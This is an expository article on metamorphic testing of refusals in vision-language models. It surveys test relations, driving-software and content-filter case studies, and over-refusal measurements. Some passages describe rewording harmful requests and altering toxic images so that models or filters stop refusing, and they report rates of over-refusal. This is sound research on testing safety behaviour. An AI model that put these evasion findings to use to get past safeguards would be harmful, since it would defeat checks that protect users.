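# Metamorphic testing of refusals in vision-language models

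## The oracle problem, vision-language models and refusals

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing its outputs on related inputs. Testers use it when the correct output for a single input is hard to determine. Refusals by vision-language models, which take text and images as input and answer in text, are one such case.

Suppose a vision-language model refuses a request about a photograph. A tester pastes the same photograph into one corner of a larger blank canvas and sends it with the same request, and the model answers. The tester can tell that something is wrong without deciding which response was right. If the request was harmless, the refusal was overcautious, and if it was harmful, the model should not have answered. If it was borderline, a sensible policy would allow either response, but the photograph's placement should not determine which one the model gives. This example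 is hypothetical, but *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) found a related effect. Whether video models noticed harmful content in a corner inset often depended on the inset's size.

### Why refusals lack a test oracle

A test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output for a given input is correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A program that squares numbers has an easy oracle, since anyone can multiply and compare. A program that finds the shortest route through a large network has no practical oracle, because confirming that no shorter route exists means solving the problem again. This difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones is the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues point out that testers with neither a specification nor an automatic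 check can only inspect the outputs by hand, and the work involved limits how much testing they do.

Refusals are a severe case of the oracle problem because the specification is a policy written in ordinary prose. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied why annotators disagree when they label outputs as safe or unsafe. They give the example of a rule against "offensive language", which leaves unclear whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks it. They distinguish vague wording from other causes of disagreement. Some annotators misread the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the model's response, and some hold different views of what counts as harm. Better training for annotators would fix the misreadings but not the differences in values. A majority vote, the usual way to settle disagreements,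 hides which cause produced them.

Labelling by hand when a model should refuse also takes a lot of work. In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sorted requests and answers, many of them about images, into four actions: allow, warn, ask for verification, refuse. Two annotators labelled each case independently, and a model flagged further disagreements. For every disputed case, a lead adjudicator and another model proposed resolutions, and three new annotators voted on them. The first two annotators had agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 labels, which left about 4,000 in dispute before counting those the model flagged. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares three automated safety classifiers and reports that they too frequently reach different decisions on the same request or response, though one of them reads only text, which may account for part of the disagreement.

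### Metamorphic relations

*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) illustrates a way around the oracle problem with a program that returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12. Few people could say whether that is correct. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on both 12 and π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without needing to know the sine of 12.

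In this example 12 is the source input and π − 12 is the follow-up input, the version that a transformation produces from the source. The equation is a metamorphic relation, a property that must hold between the outputs for a source input and its follow-up. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the general form. For a program f, a relation R covers two or more inputs together with their outputs,

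R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2,

and R must hold if f is correct.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a violation reveals a fault but agreement shows little. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such a relation is a complete oracle because it accepts all correct behaviour, but it is not a sound one because it also accepts some incorrect behaviour.

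Zheng and colleagues note that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt because of details of hardware and implementation, even when it always picks the most probable next word. A single changed decision may therefore be noise and, unlike a wrong result from the sine program, does not prove a fault.

The method comes from T. Y. Chen, a software-testing researcher then at the University of Melbourne, and two co-authors in Hong Kong. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) objected that testers studied the tests that revealed errors but set aside the ones that passed, even though a passing test contains information that can help build the next one.

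One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations cannot change the solution. On a system of three equations, their faulty program returns the correct answer (0, 0, 1/3), and a tester who substitutes that answer back into the equations finds no error. They report that when the second and third equations are swapped, the same program outputs that no solution exists. The fault was in how the program chose the next equation to work on, and the original order happened to hide it.

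Segura and colleagues point to work before 1998 that tested numerical programs against mathematical identities. They credit the 1998 report with extending the idea from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities. This extension matters for refusals because testers may want to require other relations besides an unchanged output.

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a specified way. For example, the shortest walk from home to the station is as long as the shortest walk back, so a route planner that gives two different lengths has a fault. The relation can fail for driving because of one-way streets, so it needs a precondition, a statement of what must be true of the input for the relation to apply.

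A one-way relation forbids the output from changing in one particular direction. For example, adding a word to a web search should never increase the number of results, though it may well reduce it. Segura and colleagues got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", which satisfies the relation. A change relation requires the output to differ, often in a definite way. When a cook switches a recipe calculator from four portions to eight, the amount of flour must double.

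All of these relations apply to refusals if the tester compares safety decisions (the classes to which responses belong) rather than wording. The photograph on the larger canvas requires an invariance relation. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, in effect used a one-way relation on text models when they reworded harmful requests that a model had refused and counted only changes from refusal to compliance. An example of a change relation, from He and colleagues, uses a photograph of a frayed lifting sling. A user who wants to lift a load with it should get a warning, and a user who wants to show it in a lesson, with no load on it, should get ordinary help. A model that responds to both in the same way violates the relation.

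Choosing the relation also takes judgment. He and colleagues had annotators check how the judgments on two related cases should relate, and the annotators agreed on 89.92% of 7,732 such checks, leaving disagreement on about one in ten. Agreement was a little lower on single cases, at 85.51%, and it remained lower after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.755 against 0.796). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the single cases offered four options and the checks were yes or no. They fit the idea that people find it easier to say how two decisions should relate than what each should be, but they are weak evidence for it.

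### How an image reaches the language model

Placing a photograph in the corner of a canvas changes the input to a vision-language model, even though a person still sees the same photograph. Software first resizes the image to dimensions that the model accepts, then cuts it into a grid of small square patches. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns the patches into tokens, which are lists of numbers in the same form that the model uses for pieces of text. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, each image token covers a square of 28 × 28 pixels, according to *SteeringFrames* (2026). A language model then processes the image and text tokens in one sequence and writes its response one token at a time.

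Pasting the photograph onto a larger canvas can disturb each of these steps. If the software shrinks the canvas to fit, the photograph shrinks with it and fewer tokens carry its content. Patch edges fall across different parts of the scene. The sequence containing the request now also includes tokens for empty canvas, which the source input did not have. These effects could change the model's safety decision, even though it should stay the same.

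Empty image tokens can still affect refusals. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned an image in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). In 17 of 22 model settings, this clearly changed how readily the model refused, making refusal more likely in some and less likely in others. In most of these settings, the image came after the request. A model that reads from left to right has already processed the request by then, so the image must take effect later, as the model forms its response.

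Training is another reason to expect refusals to be inconsistent when images change, because developers teach models to refuse mainly with text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains that unsafe training examples with images are much harder to collect, so a multimodal model typically inherits its safety behaviour from its language model and gets little further safety training. How well refusal behaviour learned from text carries over to image tokens needs to be measured.

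### Refusal and over-refusal

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) defines refusal as declining, explicitly or implicitly, to carry out the central request. An attempt at the task does not count as a refusal, even if it comes with warnings, and neither does a reply that the task cannot be done. Three people independently labelled 50 responses using these guidelines, and each pair agreed on 82% to 90% of them, so there is still some room for dispute about whether a model refused.

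Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that the model ought to answer. Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, studied it by rendering written instructions as images and asking models only to describe the image. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) refused 70.4% of the time when the image contained a harmful instruction and 0.6% when it contained a harmless counterpart. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the time when the instruction was harmful. Ren and colleagues count refusals of the harmful images as over-refusal, because describing a picture is a harmless task. They want models to give a safe completion, a response that does the harmless part of a task and withholds or warns about the rest. They concede that repeating the harmful text carries some risk of spreading it. A reader who gives that risk more weight will consider some of the same refusals prudent, and more data on GPT-4.1 would not settle the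 disagreement.

The definition requires an oracle because of the word "ought". A judge (the model or person that assigns a response to a class) can usually tell from a response whether it is a refusal, but whether the model should have refused depends on policy. An invariance test needs only the judge's classifications of the responses to the source input and the follow-up. When the two classifications differ, the test does not show whether the model over-refused one input or wrongly answered the other.

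### Benchmarks and worst-case searches

Researchers usually evaluate refusals by running a model on a benchmark of requests labelled harmful or harmless and reporting how often its responses match the labels. Unlike an invariance test, this measures correctness, but the results are only as reliable as the labels. They also provide little evidence about how the model responds to versions of a request that are not in the benchmark.

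DUAL-Bench has 2,400 instructions, half of them harmful and half harmless counterparts. Each appears as an original image and in five altered versions that keep the meaning, including a rotated version and one with a changed background. Ren and colleagues recompute the refusal rate for each alteration and measure how much it changes. A metamorphic test could use the same images but would compare decisions pair by pair, which can give a very different result. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests, and after a rotation it answers eight of those 60 and refuses eight others that it had answered. The refusal rate is still 60%, but the violation rate, the share of source and follow-up pairs whose decisions break the relation, is 16%.

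Automated red-teaming searches for worst-case inputs. A program revises a prompt based on the target model's responses until the model complies or the budget runs out. A success shows that someone looking for a failure can find one, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary variation would cause one. In a metamorphic test, by contrast, the tester chooses the transformations beforehand and applies them regardless of the model's responses, so the violation rate describes how the model behaves under those changes. A low violation rate under cropping and resizing is no evidence of how the model would respond to a determined attacker.

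Moshood and colleagues make the same distinction between their tests and such searches, and their results show why the output of either kind of test should be checked. They took 97 requests from a safety benchmark, produced 1,836 reworded versions by seven fixed methods, and ran them on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which refused more than 95% of the originals. Automated classifiers flagged 312 changes from refusal to compliance. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of them. In the other 293, either the rewording had lost the harmful intent of the original or the response had not really complied.

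## What metamorphic tests found in driving software and content filters

Researchers applied metamorphic relations to self-driving cars, and later to the filters that screen social media posts, several years before the refusal tests described above. Their results show how strongly software can react to a change that should not matter. They also show that the number of violations can differ greatly from the number of faults, as in the refusal tests, where 19 of 312 cases were confirmed.

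### Missing obstacles in Baidu's Apollo

Apollo is software from the Chinese company Baidu that other companies can use to build self-driving cars. It relies partly on LiDAR, a laser scanner on the roof that measures distances in every direction. Each frame is a cloud of more than 100,000 points. Apollo first uses a detailed map to discard the points outside the region of interest, meaning the roads and junctions where the car can drive. A neural network then picks out obstacles among the remaining points, and a further step draws a box around each one. The scanner produces over a million points a second, so nobody can check by hand whether the software has processed them correctly.

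In early 2018, a team of researchers tested these steps with a single relation. They took a frame A and made a follow-up frame A′, identical except for some extra points scattered at random outside the region of interest. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo detects in A, and O′ the set that it detects in A′, then the relation is

O ⊆ O′.

The relation requires Apollo to detect every obstacle from the source frame in the follow-up as well, though it may detect additional obstacles in A′. The extra points represent dust, sensor noise or an insect 100 metres away, none of which should hide a pedestrian in front of the car. Baidu's specification of the map filter also supports the relation, because the filter should remove such points before the network runs.

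The frames came from real scenes that Baidu's engineers recorded in September 2017. The team ran three series of 1,000 pairs, with 10, 100 and 1,000 extra points, and gave each point a random height and reflected brightness. Apollo lost obstacles in 2.7%, 12.1% and 33.5% of the pairs, respectively. Even 1,000 extra points amount to less than 1% of a frame. The losses affected all four of Apollo's categories: cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. Apollo lost three cars in one frame after the team added 1,000 points, and a pedestrian in another after it added 10.

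These rates come from a weaker check than the full relation. To simplify implementation, the team compared only the number of obstacles and recorded a violation when O′ had fewer than O. If a pedestrian vanished from O′ while a phantom cyclist appeared in it, the counts would match and the pair would pass. The violation rates for the full relation are therefore at least as high as those reported.

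The team reported no repeat runs on an unchanged frame, so some of the variation in Apollo's output could be due to chance. But chance variation would not increase with the number of added points, so it can explain at most the 2.7% in the first series and a similarly small part of the other two.

The team reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. Eight days later, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber used the same model of scanner but different software, so the Apollo test is not evidence of what caused that crash. Apollo's perception team replied on 19 March, acknowledging that the fault "might happen". It suggested fine-tuning the network on altered copies of its training data, for which the failing frames would be suitable.

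A later version of Apollo was still sensitive to small changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested five detectors, including the one in Apollo 5.5, with changes about as small as a scanner's measurement error. Shifting points throughout the frame by less than two centimetres changed the number of obstacles Apollo detected by 6.4% to 6.8%, depending on how they distributed the shifts.

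Pham and colleagues also ran every detector five times on the same data to measure chance variation. For one detector, PointRCNN, identical runs differed by four to seven obstacles out of roughly 13,000, while the two-centimetre shifts changed its count by up to 2,285.

### Steering angles and tolerance

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tried their tool DeepTest on three neural networks from a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks compute a steering angle from camera images. DeepTest alters the images to imitate weather or a displaced camera, for instance with fog, rain, blur, a change of brightness or a small rotation. Unlike obstacle detection, which either succeeds or fails, a steering angle can be slightly off, so the tool had to allow for small deviations.

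The obvious relation would require the same angle before and after. Tian and colleagues rejected it because a scene has no single correct angle. A car can take the same bend safely at slightly different angles, so a test for exact equality would report many harmless differences as faults. A very loose relation has the opposite defect, since it lets real faults pass. Their compromise ties the tolerance to the errors that the network already makes on unaltered images:

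(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ × MSE_orig

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human label, the angle treated as correct for image i, and θₜᵢ is the network's output for the altered image. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images, the average of (θ̂ᵢ − θₒᵢ)², where θₒᵢ is its output for original image i. The tester chooses λ, the multiple of MSE_orig that the squared error on an altered image may reach. The networks output angles in units of 25 degrees. For a network with an MSE_orig of 0.06, setting λ to 5 allows a squared error of 0.3, or a deviation of about 14 degrees.

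The formula compares the follow-up output with a human label, not the source output, so it requires the labels that metamorphic testing usually avoids. It can also report a violation when the network gives the same wrong angle both times, whereas comparing the two outputs would show no violation.

Tian and colleagues added a second condition because some alterations, such as a rotation by 30 degrees, can change the correct steering angle. They counted a simple alteration only if the network's mean squared error on all the images altered in that way stayed within a margin ε of its error on the originals. This excludes alterations that make the relation invalid, but it also excludes any valid alteration that the network handles badly throughout, which is the kind of weakness a tester would most want to find.

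With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors. Fog produced 4,448 of them, rain 741, the simple alterations 330, and a search that combined alterations 820. One network made 4,112 of the fog errors. After a manual check, DeepTest counted 130 of the reported errors, or about 2%, as false alarms. The share was higher among the simple alterations, at 27 of 330, or about 8%.

The totals depend heavily on the tolerance and would be misleading if reported without it. For the simple alterations, with ε unchanged, the number of errors falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10.

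Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, criticized DeepTest's weather effects as unrealistic. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, and the rain looked like a set of lines drawn over the scene. A wrong steering angle could therefore result from the unrealistic image rather than a flaw in the driving network. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain. They then used it to turn sunny driving scenes into snowy and rainy ones. This added snow to the tests, which a simple filter cannot reproduce because snow covers the road and the trees in different ways.

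DeepRoad also does not use the human label. It compares the two steering angles and records an inconsistency when they differ by more than a fixed number of degrees. The table gives the number of inconsistencies for three networks from the Udacity competition.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
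| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn's results look more like a complete breakdown than a moderate sensitivity to weather, since its count for rain is the same at 10 degrees as at 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it doesn't use driving history. The test itself may also be responsible, because Autumn works from the apparent motion between images, and artificial snow or rain that flickers from frame to frame could look like motion. The DeepRoad paper judges the realism of its images by eye and reports no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from its figures which explanation is right.

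Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although the other two had placed above it in the competition, so a ranking by consistency need not match a ranking by accuracy.

Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because they tested networks that only steered. More recent work tests complete driving systems in simulation. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a driving system, with Interfuser as their example. Their tool varies both the traffic scenario and the change applied to it, and searches for cases in which one version breaks a relation much more severely than the other. It starts from scenarios based on recorded driving and penalises scenarios that stray far from it.

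The tool found more distinct severe differences than simpler searches did. This helps developers find what an update has broken, and the same design would suit testing a new version of a vision-language model. But Yousefizadeh and colleagues searched for bad cases, as automated red-teaming does, and did not estimate how common they are.

### Two cautionary cases

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland tested drone control software in a simulator. They rotated and shifted the surroundings and checked whether the drone still behaved the same way. This exposed a fault in the obstacle-avoidance software, which mishandled certain numerical values and made the drone crash. After hundreds of rotations, they also noticed that the drone had trouble landing in some orientations.

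The researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell across the landing pad and caused the violation. They had meant to test whether direction mattered, but they had also changed the lighting. The drone's sensitivity to light was a real weakness, and they fixed it with a less sensitive vision sensor. But a tester who blamed the rotation would have searched in vain for a fault in how the drone handles it.

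The same thing can easily happen with images. A photograph moved to the corner of a larger canvas may also shrink, so if the decision changes, position and size are both possible causes.

The other case concerns tests that are unfair to the software. Han and Zhou (2020), in *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Apollo in simulated scenes where obstacles could suddenly appear or disappear. These scenes were deliberately unrealistic, and a collision did not necessarily mean the software was at fault, since no driver could stop for an obstacle that appeared a metre ahead. Han and Zhou therefore used metamorphic relations in a second stage to separate genuine failures from false alarms.

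For example, if a car hits an obstacle and still hits it when it appears much farther away, with ample room to brake, the collision cannot be due to a lack of stopping distance. With this kind of filtering, the tests found a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and Apollo's developers confirmed some of the failures. The raw number of collisions would have been much less useful for assessing the software.

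### Content filters

A content filter resembles a refusing model more closely than driving software does, because it classifies messages as toxic or non-toxic and the line between the two depends on a policy. *MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested filters for text. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested filters on images that contain text, using a tool named OASIS. The toxic material in both was abuse, pornography and malicious advertising, in English and Chinese.

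Both projects began with a pilot study of how people alter messages and images to get past filters. For MTTM, three annotators read 2,000 messages from four sources, labelled 1,476 of them as toxic, and found that the senders had deliberately altered 121 of those. For OASIS, three annotators examined 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms and found 240 that were both toxic and deliberately altered. The researchers derived 11 relations for MTTM and 21 for OASIS from these samples.

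They required the alteration in each relation to preserve the meaning of the source, resemble something that real users send, and have a clear definition. Any relation that expects the same class before and after the alteration depends on the first requirement. The second is easy to neglect because a program can generate endless inputs that nobody would send. A tester of refusals could keep all three requirements but, to test how a model treats ordinary users, might draw the alterations from ordinary use, such as screenshots and photographs of a screen.

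People then checked samples of the altered messages. For MTTM, two annotators rated 100 sentences per relation from 1 to 5. They saw the sentences one at a time in shuffled order, so that they could not use the original to work out what the altered version was supposed to mean. The average ratings were 4.51 for toxicity and 4.12 for realism. For OASIS, 20 crowd workers rated ten images per relation, and the corresponding averages were 4.46 and 4.05.

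These scores are reassuring about the tests as a whole, but they are averages across all the relations. If one of the 21 alterations in OASIS had made every message unreadable, the average would have dropped by only about 0.2. Separate scores for each relation would have been more informative.

Both projects first ran the unaltered messages through the filter under test and kept only those it classed as toxic. They then calculated an error-finding rate, the share of altered messages that the filter classed as non-toxic. This is the violation rate of a one-way relation. It cannot show whether a filter wrongly blocks harmless messages after they are altered, because the test includes no harmless messages.

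In the MTTM tests, the highest rate for any single relation was 83.9% for Google's filter, 82.5% for Huawei's, 52.2% for Baidu's and 91.2% for models from academic research. In the OASIS tests, all five commercial filters reached 100% on at least one relation. The same five filters detected an average of 97.8% of 150 unaltered toxic images the researchers collected from the internet, so they were not weak in general.

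However, the maxima are a poor guide to typical behaviour, because every commercial filter in the OASIS tests also had relations with rates of 4% or less. For one simple geometric change to abusive messages, the rate was 0% for Google's filter and 100% for Baidu's. Neither an average over relations nor a figure of "up to 100%" would show this difference.

Filters are also hard to compare, because each is tested only on the messages it initially classed as toxic. In the MTTM tests, Google's filter classed 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages as toxic, while Huawei's classed only 598 of 1,515. A filter that catches only the most blatant messages is tested on easier cases, and it may look stable for that reason alone.

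The OASIS results are also harder to interpret because the source is text and the follow-up is an altered picture of that text, so both the format and the alteration could affect the result. The commercial filters had very low rates on some relations, which shows that they could usually read text in pictures, so the format alone does not explain their high rates on others. The academic pipeline, which extracts the text from the image and then classifies it, had a rate of at least 44% on every relation, and some of its errors may come from poor text recognition in general. An unaltered picture of the text would have been a better source input.

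Retraining the filters on failing cases reduced their errors. For MTTM, Wang and colleagues added 300 failing cases to an abuse detector's training data. The error-finding rates fell from 12–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while accuracy on the original test set barely changed (from 91.5% to 91.2%). For OASIS, Wang and colleagues used 1,000 failing images to retrain both the text recogniser and the detector, and the error-finding rates fell from 44–100% to 4–36%.

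These improvements may not extend to other kinds of alteration, because the researchers retested with the same kinds they had trained on. They also labelled every added example as toxic, so a detector could lower its error-finding rate by learning that altered text is toxic whatever it says. Neither the one-way test nor a test set of mostly unaltered messages would reveal this. A vision-language model could similarly learn to refuse any photograph in an unusual frame.

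### Language models and questions about images

Content filters output a class, but language models respond in free text, which gives a test more ways to go wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens. They collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now well behind current models. The tasks were answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying relationships between people or things in a text.

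On average, 18% of the tests ended in a violation. The rate varied from 0% to 80% between relations but much less between models, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. In a manual check of more than 900 violations, 62% were judged to be genuine faults. The sample was drawn equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% may not hold for all violations. If it did, about 11% of the tests would have found a genuine fault.

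The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much when the relation required the same output, or too little when it required a different one. In one example, a program meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so the model's different answer was not good evidence of a fault.

Other false alarms came from comparing outputs, because the test sometimes treated two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as different answers. This did not happen when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three fixed labels. Refusals also fall into a few classes, which may help, but a judge has to assign each response to a class first, and its mistakes can also create false violations.

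Cho and colleagues also reran all 99,099 violations until each had ten results. Only 28% occurred every time, and 62% occurred in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. That seems generous, because 38% occurred in half of the runs or fewer. They reran only the tests that had failed the first time, so the results do not show how many passing tests would have failed on another run.

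The data came with correct answers, which made it possible to compare the two kinds of test. In about 11% of cases, the relation failed although the model had answered the source input correctly, so a benchmark using only the source would have missed the problem. In about 27%, the relation held although the source answer was wrong. In those cases, the model was usually wrong in a similar way both times.

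*MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies metamorphic testing to vision-language models, but for ordinary questions about images, not refusals. Each of its four relations rewords the question and changes the image. One mildly adjusts properties such as brightness or scale, one changes a single object, one gives the image a new background or artistic style, and one adds text.

The average failure rate ranged from 5.8% to 14.4%, depending on the system. The relation that changes backgrounds and styles had an average failure rate of 9.1% on questions that require outside knowledge and 9.3% on questions about text in the image. With added text, the rate was much higher on questions about text in the image (13.5%) than on questions that require outside knowledge (5.8%).

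These figures are less directly useful for refusals than they appear. Every relation changes the question as well as the image, so a failure under a new background may be due to the new wording. The method also depends on knowing the correct answer, although Xu and colleagues present it as label-free, because a system passes only if all its answers match that one. They gave the model the source and its altered versions together, in varying orders, so one answer could influence the next. They also don't report what share of the failures were false alarms. This matters most for the images of text, some of which they mirrored, because it is debatable whether a question about a book's title is still the same question when the title is reversed.

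### What carries over to refusals

Paired comparison needs little change to test refusals in vision-language models. The tester only has to send the source and follow-up inputs in separate conversations, so that the first response cannot affect the second. Experience with driving software and language models suggests changing one thing in the input at a time and having people inspect a sample of the violations for each relation, because the share of false alarms varies so much between relations.

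Tolerance needs more adaptation because safety decisions, unlike deviations in degrees, have no numerical scale. They can be ordered from refusal through safe completion to answer, but the distances between them are undefined. It makes more sense to apply the tolerance to the rate over many pairs.

Refusal tests can follow DeepTest's formula, which compares errors on altered images with the errors the network makes anyway. For refusals, the closest equivalent that needs no labels is repeat disagreement, which is how often two runs on the same input end in different decisions. If a tester runs several hundred pairs and 6% disagree, a violation rate of 7% after a change of background is little evidence that the background matters, but a rate of 25% is strong evidence.

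One-way relations can also be used to test refusals, but they require some knowledge of the source input. In the Apollo test, a missed obstacle was clearly the worse error, and the filter tests started from collections of toxic messages. A tester can forbid a change from refusal to answer when a request is clearly harmful, and from answer to refusal when it is clearly harmless. Testing only the harmful requests would favour a model that refuses everything. An invariance relation is the better choice for borderline requests.

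A one-way test can also mislead if the tester keeps only requests that the model refused on a single run, as the filter tests kept only messages that the filter had flagged. For example, a model might refuse a borderline request half of the time. The request enters the test only if the model happens to refuse it, and the model will then answer the follow-up half of the time even if the transformation has no effect. To account for this, the tester can rerun the unchanged source request and see how often the model refuses it again.

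Refusal tests lack the physical standard behind the driving tests. If testers disagree about how much a steering angle may vary, they can work out whether the car would leave its lane. Similarly, under Baidu's specification, points off the road should not affect the detection of obstacles on it. Refusals can be judged only against the policy, which must also define which parts of an image are irrelevant. For the frayed lifting sling, it matters whether the sling will carry a load, while the colour of the wall behind it presumably does not. Testers who agree on everything a model said could therefore still disagree about whether it had violated a relation, unless they had agreed beforehand on what the policy treats as part of the request.

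## Defining the safety decision that is compared

Testers also have to agree on how to determine the safety decisions that they compare. For an image x and a request q, the decision is

D(x, q) = J(M(x, q)),

where the model M produces a response and the judge J assigns it to a class. If T is a transformation of the image, an invariance relation requires

D(T(x), q) = D(x, q).

This equation can fail because the model treats the changed image differently, which is what the tester wants to detect. It can also fail because some other setting changed between the two runs, or because the judge put two equivalent responses in different classes.

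### What must stay fixed across a pair

The request must have the same wording in both runs, with its parts in the same order. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 900 questions that the attached images could not answer. They put an instruction about when to refuse either before or after the question. Moving the instruction changed whether the model refused in 13.7% to 23.6% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Two models refused about 8 percentage points less often when an instruction to refuse for lack of evidence came after the question rather than before it, while the third refused 14.9 points more often. The questions were not harmful, so the figures may not apply to safety refusals. But a tester who let the prompt's layout vary could easily mistake an effect of this size for an effect of the image.

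The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, must also stay the same. Moshood and colleagues used no system prompt. An added instruction can change many responses even when the overall refusal rate barely moves. When Suresh and colleagues put a safety instruction before the question, one model's refusal rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, yet 21.8% of its responses changed class.

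Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested seven text models at a very high temperature of 2.0. On average, the models still refused only 91.9% of the requests they had refused when always picking the most probable token. The tester should therefore fix the temperature, as well as the maximum response length. Some developers don't allow this. GPT-5.5 accepts no temperature setting while its reasoning is on, so Moshood and colleagues kept the defaults and recorded the dated version of the model.

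Reasoning mode determines whether a model works through a problem before it responds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off. The style of the models' refusals differed little on average, but the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9% with reasoning on. A tester who wants to compare kinds of refusal should keep both the reasoning mode and the level of effort constant.

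### Testing the model or the product

Many products also have an external filter, a separate program that screens requests or responses. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a text model without a filter answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from one benchmark. With the filter added, 517 of the 520 were blocked before they reached the model. The filter also blocked 24 harmless requests from another benchmark, and the model refused three more. Someone who saw only the outcomes would attribute all 27 over-refusals to the model.

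*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that can generate images, separates system-level refusals, where the user gets an error message or nothing, from model-level refusals, where the model writes that it declines. A tester should record the two separately. A blocked request counts as a refusal in a test of the product, because the user gets no answer, but as missing data in a test of the model alone. A time-out counts as missing data in both tests.

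Testing through a developer's programming interface (API) instead of its app may still test more than the model. Li and colleagues used an API, and safety filters still blocked 2% of their requests.

Results from an API may not hold for the app either. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, gave four models a message from someone injured in a quarrel, 30 times each through an API, a voice app and a text app. Every response through the API and the text app advised medical care, but only 10 to 25 of each model's 30 responses through the voice app did. No model asked whether the user was safe when tested through the API, while one asked in 28 of its 30 text app responses. The apps and APIs ran different versions of the models, so the interface may not be the only cause of these differences. It also means that someone testing through an API may not be testing the version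 that people use.

M in the formula can stand for the model or the whole product, as long as the tester says which. Testing both helps locate a fault. If the product breaks a relation that the model alone satisfies, the fault is probably in the filter or the app's handling of the image.

### Two classes or four

The simplest judge sorts responses into refusals and answers. A finer scheme, adapted from the labels that Ren and colleagues used, has four classes:

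- A direct refusal states that the model will not do the task or that nobody should.
- An indirect refusal offers something else and leaves the task undone.
- A safe completion does the harmless part and withholds or warns about the rest.
- An answer does the whole task without such a limit.

The idea of safe completion comes from OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that earlier training taught models to judge the user's apparent intent, which made them brittle. They show OpenAI's model o3 answering a neutrally worded technical question about setting off fireworks and refusing a more suspicious request for the same information. Their alternative is to judge the output. During training, each response earns a reward

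r = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous response earns nothing however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, whereas one that offers a useful alternative earns more.

In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated a model trained this way about as safe as one trained to refuse (0.90 versus 0.87). They judged it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. A scheme with only two classes has no category for the intermediate responses that this training encourages.

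Researchers use the term "safe completion" in different ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses it for responses that keep the refusal and add explanations and alternatives. In the scheme above, many of these responses would be indirect refusals.

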